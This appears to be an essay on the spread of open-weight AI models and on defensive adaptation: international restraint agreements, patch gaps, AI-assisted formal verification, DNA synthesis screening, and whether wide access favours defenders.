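American checks would affect Z.ai and Moonshot only if the two companies trained on American-controlled servers. US limits on chip sales affect Chinese developers more directly. AsiaOne credits those limits with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to get around the limits.

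### Publication abroad and agreement among a few developers

A country can punish only the companies under its jurisdiction. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a developer in Beijing could still have published its weights, and Californians could have downloaded them. Once weights are published anywhere, people around the world can download them, and no later rule can recall the copies.

The number of developers able to make such a release is therefore important. If n developers have a dangerous ability and each independently has a probability p of publishing it within a year, the chance that none of them does is:

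P(no release) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers each have a 20% chance of publishing a model, the chance that all of them refrain is only 11%. With four developers it is 41%. If an agreement reduced each developer's chance of publishing to 2%, the chance that all ten refrain would rise to 82%. Real developers copy one another, so these figures only illustrate how much the outcome depends on the least cautious developer.

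People who think restraint is possible point out that few companies have the money, chips and skilled staff to train a leading model. Most of those companies are in the United States and China, so two governments could influence nearly all of them. An agreement about publication would also be easier to verify than one about secret research, because anyone can see when a company posts its weights.

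China and the United States have some common interests. China's draft is meant to keep AI malware tools away from non-state groups, and its commerce ministry says China wants to cooperate with other countries on the uncontrolled spread of AI. According to AsiaOne, Beijing and Washington have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. None of this limits what companies may publish. The declaration from an international summit in Paris in February 2025 supported open-source AI but did not address the most capable models, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

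Developers that are behind have a strong reason to stay out of an agreement to withhold weights. Publishing weights wins them customers they might not win with a closed service, and withholding them would favour the American companies in the lead. Training costs also keep falling, so an agreement will need to include more developers.

Models that are already public pose the hardest problem. Z.ai and Moonshot made GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro by further training models that anyone can download, and many more companies can afford to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. An agreement among the few developers that can train a leading model would not bind these other companies, though not all of them could match what Z.ai did.

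## Protecting the targets instead of restricting the model, 2025 to 2026

No government can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so their release shifts attention to protecting the computers, hospitals and people that an attacker might target. Several researchers had already argued that societies should use restrictions mainly to gain time while they prepare for dangerous AI to spread. Some preparations in software take only weeks, but many in biology and heavy industry take a year or more, longer than closed models have kept their lead over open ones.

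### Restriction as a way to buy time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing AI and changing the world around it. Refusal training, filters and staged releases affect which abilities exist and who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm those abilities cause, on the assumption that they will spread. Governments similarly try to cut emissions while preparing for the warming they fail to prevent.

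Falling costs are one reason to adapt. The computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As a capability gets cheaper, a government trying to contain it has to supervise smaller and smaller groups, and perhaps eventually individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider such supervision impractical and undesirable.

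Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying indefinitely to stop dangerous models from spreading. She accepts that such models could help terrorists. But she points out that a policy against misuse has to contain a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and any fixed level soon becomes cheap to reach.

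She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* observes that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Even so, those controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

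Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. The buffer can therefore be longer than the capability gap, which starts only when a closed model has the ability. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

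She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. She also calls her list of preparations a sketch by someone who is not an expert in either field. Bernardi and colleagues likewise make no claims about the merits of their examples. Both sources therefore make a stronger case for adapting in general than for any particular measure.

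### Where preparation can interrupt harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from the misuse of a model, to a successful attack, to the wider damage that follows. Society can intervene before each of these stages and can also speed up recovery afterwards.

Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a city's electricity. Governments can discourage an attack by agreeing to pursue such groups across borders. If the group attacks anyway, the power company may stop it because it has repaired its software or another company has shared a warning. If the power fails, backup generators limit the damage by keeping hospitals running. Engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner, and compensation can spread the cost.

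These measures multiply one another's effects:

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If each of the three falls by half, the expected damage falls to an eighth. No single measure has to be perfect, and all of them work regardless of which model the attackers use or whether it refuses requests. They also help against attackers who use no AI.

Somebody has to choose the measures and keep them up to date. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses a risk, selects a response, carries it out and measures the result. Institutes such as AISI already do much of the assessment. Carrying out the response can take far longer, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, calls for agencies that oversee infrastructure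 or chemical weapons to work directly with AI institutes. The agencies could tell testers which threats matter and see early what models can do. The paper presents resilience as a complement to better safeguards and common standards for release.

### Getting fixes to users

Epoch AI demonstrated that an attacker with GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into an attack within two days, while researchers traditionally allow users about 45 days to update. Automatic updates are the most direct way to shorten this patch gap. When software runs on its maker's own servers, as webmail does, the maker can install the fix for everyone at once.

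Many organisations delay updates for good reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals and airlines had to cancel appointments and flights. A hospital that tests each update first avoids such failures but stays exposed to attack for longer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to supply security updates, and to install them automatically by default where that suits the product. Most of its requirements are due to take effect in December 2027.

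Someone also has to write the fixes, and volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. AI can draft repairs, but *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) found that it often drafts bad ones. The researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, asked the versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that vetted defenders get to repair six serious flaws. They varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried colleague might.

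A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to reach the flaw without making the program behave incorrectly. Few repairs did both. The models often blocked some ways and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them. They had chosen difficult flaws, so the models may do better on ordinary ones. Still, the finding suggests that money for skilled reviewers would help maintainers more than credits for using a model.

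### Checking software before it ships

A flaw that a company removes before release never needs a patch. AI models can review code as programmers write it and look for problems that older tools miss. Fuzzers detect crashes, but many programs do something wrong without crashing, such as showing one customer another customer's invoices. These logic bugs violate rules that the programmers had in mind but never wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them. The simplest methods worked best in its tests, which is encouraging for small companies that could not easily set up a complicated system.

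Searching for flaws cannot show that none remain. An input of only 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so no fuzzer can try them all. Formal verification covers every input with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. It used to be too slow for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

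In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make such proofs cheap enough for wide use. He argued in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) that a model's tendency to make things up matters little here, because the proof checker, a small and trustworthy program, rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. They started with fuzz tests that already existed in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Each test feeds data into a particular part of a library and watches for failures. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about the compiled program, the version that a chip actually runs:

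for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion

An assertion is a check in code that confirms something that should always be true. Claude wrote the no-crash proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

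The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 chip instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to if the checker is sound. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs in the process that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

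### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee applies only to the code that each test reaches, under the conditions that Anthropic and Theorem modelled. They assumed a program that does one thing at a time, contains all the code it needs and has a fixed amount of memory. Many real programs run several tasks at once or load shared code when they start, and either can introduce errors that the proofs do not cover. The proofs also do not cover faulty hardware, and Claude could not complete a proof for some programs.

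The compiled programs were for RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86, which most servers and many laptops use. A proof about RISC-V instructions does not carry over to the x86 version of the same library. Verification on x86 is harder but has begun. On October 30 the security company Zellic announced a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip believes it is the first such proof published.

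A program can also be free of crashes and still be insecure. The website that shows customers each other's invoices might pass every one of these proofs. Ruling out that error requires a specification of exactly who may see which invoice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing such specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the need for a specification doesn't depend on who makes the argument.

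The same technique could catch some of the bad repairs that Mierczuk and colleagues found. A repair that passes the tests but leaves a memory error would fail a proof that covers all inputs. A repair that changes what the program does might still pass, unless the specification also describes the behaviour it changed.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, with a plan for getting people to adopt the verified code. For larger programs and for organisations that need protection sooner, it recommends looking for other measures as well.

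### Biological defences and who must provide them

In biology, society can still control access to synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from specialised companies or make it with a benchtop machine. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works even if an open-weight model has already answered all of an attacker's questions.

Screening in the United States was largely voluntary until the White House issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and report suspicious ones. They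 must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to every supplier, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them.

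Other gaps would remain even then. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports criticisms from American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, considers the minimum order length a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to exchange or buy back old machines but do not have to. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. NIST, which has to write the standards and test suppliers, is not guaranteed enough money for the work.

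The rules apply only in the United States, though Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

The organisation Sentinel Bio has set out what it would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, the share that would catch a dangerous order is:

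0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

More than a quarter of suppliers could still let the order through, so Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers those are.

If someone releases a pathogen, early detection gives everybody else more time to respond. Health agencies can test patients and sewage for signs of an unusual infection. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to maintain disease surveillance and to report potential international emergencies to the World Health Organization. They leave governments a lot of freedom in how to do this, and poorer countries often lack the laboratories for it.

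Protective equipment works even before anyone has identified the pathogen. A good mask filters an unknown virus as well as a familiar one, but hospitals must have masks when the outbreak starts, so Toner suggests stockpiles. She also proposes research on broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. These measures depend mainly on government budgets. Gronvall, too, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

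AI may speed up some of this work. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its dangers.

### Which preparations fit into four to seven months

A capability gap of four to seven months is about 122 to 213 days. At the pace assumed earlier, writing a fix and getting it installed takes 59 days, which leaves 63 to 154 days to find and confirm the flaw. This schedule is realistic for one serious flaw but much less realistic for the thousands that maintainers have not yet repaired.

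| Preparation | Time needed | Within 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a software flaw and get the fix installed | About 2 months | Yes |
| Prove limited properties of 123 libraries | A few weeks, plus time for adoption | The proofs, yes |
| Phase in the US policy on DNA orders | About 11 months | No |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine, at the Covid-19 pace | About 11 months | No |
| Reach Sentinel Bio's goals for DNA suppliers | Until 2030 | No |
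| Replace old industrial equipment | Years | No |

Power stations, waterworks and factories often keep control equipment for well over a decade. Some of it no longer receives security updates, and operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can replace it. In the meantime, they can disconnect the equipment from the internet, limit who can reach it and practise running the plant by hand. They can do much of this within months. These measures make the equipment's flaws harder to reach and the consequences of an attack less severe, but they leave the flaws in place.

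Slow decisions can use up as much of the buffer as technical obstacles do. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order. If it had met that deadline, in about August 2025, the same phase-in would have ended around July 2026. The policy now takes full effect in October 2027, about two years after Toner judged that the buffer had begun.

Measures that take years are still worthwhile, because each new generation of models starts another gap. A water company that replaces its controllers by 2030 won't be protected against the models of 2026, but it will be better prepared for later ones. Such work has to begin before anyone can test the capability it guards against, which is why Toner emphasizes forecasting.

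### Whether defenders gain more from wide access

The history of fuzzers gives some support to Joshua Saxe's argument that wide access to AI favours defenders. When programmers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers did. But fuzzers became essential to defence, and Anthropic thinks most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers.

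The creator of afl-fuzz, one of the best-known fuzzers, made a similar point in an online discussion of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. He wrote that fuzzers found tens of thousands of bugs in critical software and strained open-source maintainers, but "We survived". He was less optimistic about large organisations, because AI can cheaply try "every door handle" of a company's network.

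The difference between these two cases explains much of the disagreement. A company that writes software can search its code before an attacker sees it, and each flaw it removes disappears for all future customers. A company that uses software has to keep every computer up to date. Suppose it has 500 computers, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing an important fix. The chance that at least one is exposed is:

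1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

If automatic updates cut the chance for each computer to 0.1%, the result falls to about 39%. An attacker who can check every computer with little effort will probably find the one the company missed.

One opening is rarely enough to do serious damage, however. The simulated attack in AISI's first range took 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step and could stop the attack as soon as they did, the attacker would get through unnoticed only about 3% of the time:

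0.9³² ≈ 0.03

With a 2% chance of detection per step, the attacker would succeed 52% of the time. The steps of a real attack are not independent, and an AI agent may finish before anyone reads the alert. But the comparison shows why monitoring matters so much to an organisation that cannot patch everything.

Wide access therefore seems likely to help defenders most where a few skilled companies write the software and can update it for everyone, as with browsers and cloud services. It may favour attackers for years in places with old equipment and few security staff. Bernardi and colleagues expect defensive AI to improve the balance if the best models find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. For that, defenders need people who can install the fixes and access to the best models, which trusted-access programmes still give to only some of them.

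In biology, defenders gain less from access to a model alone. A better model may help a developer choose which vaccines to test, but a vaccine still needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Attackers also face physical obstacles, which DNA screening can add to, but they do not have to protect a whole population.
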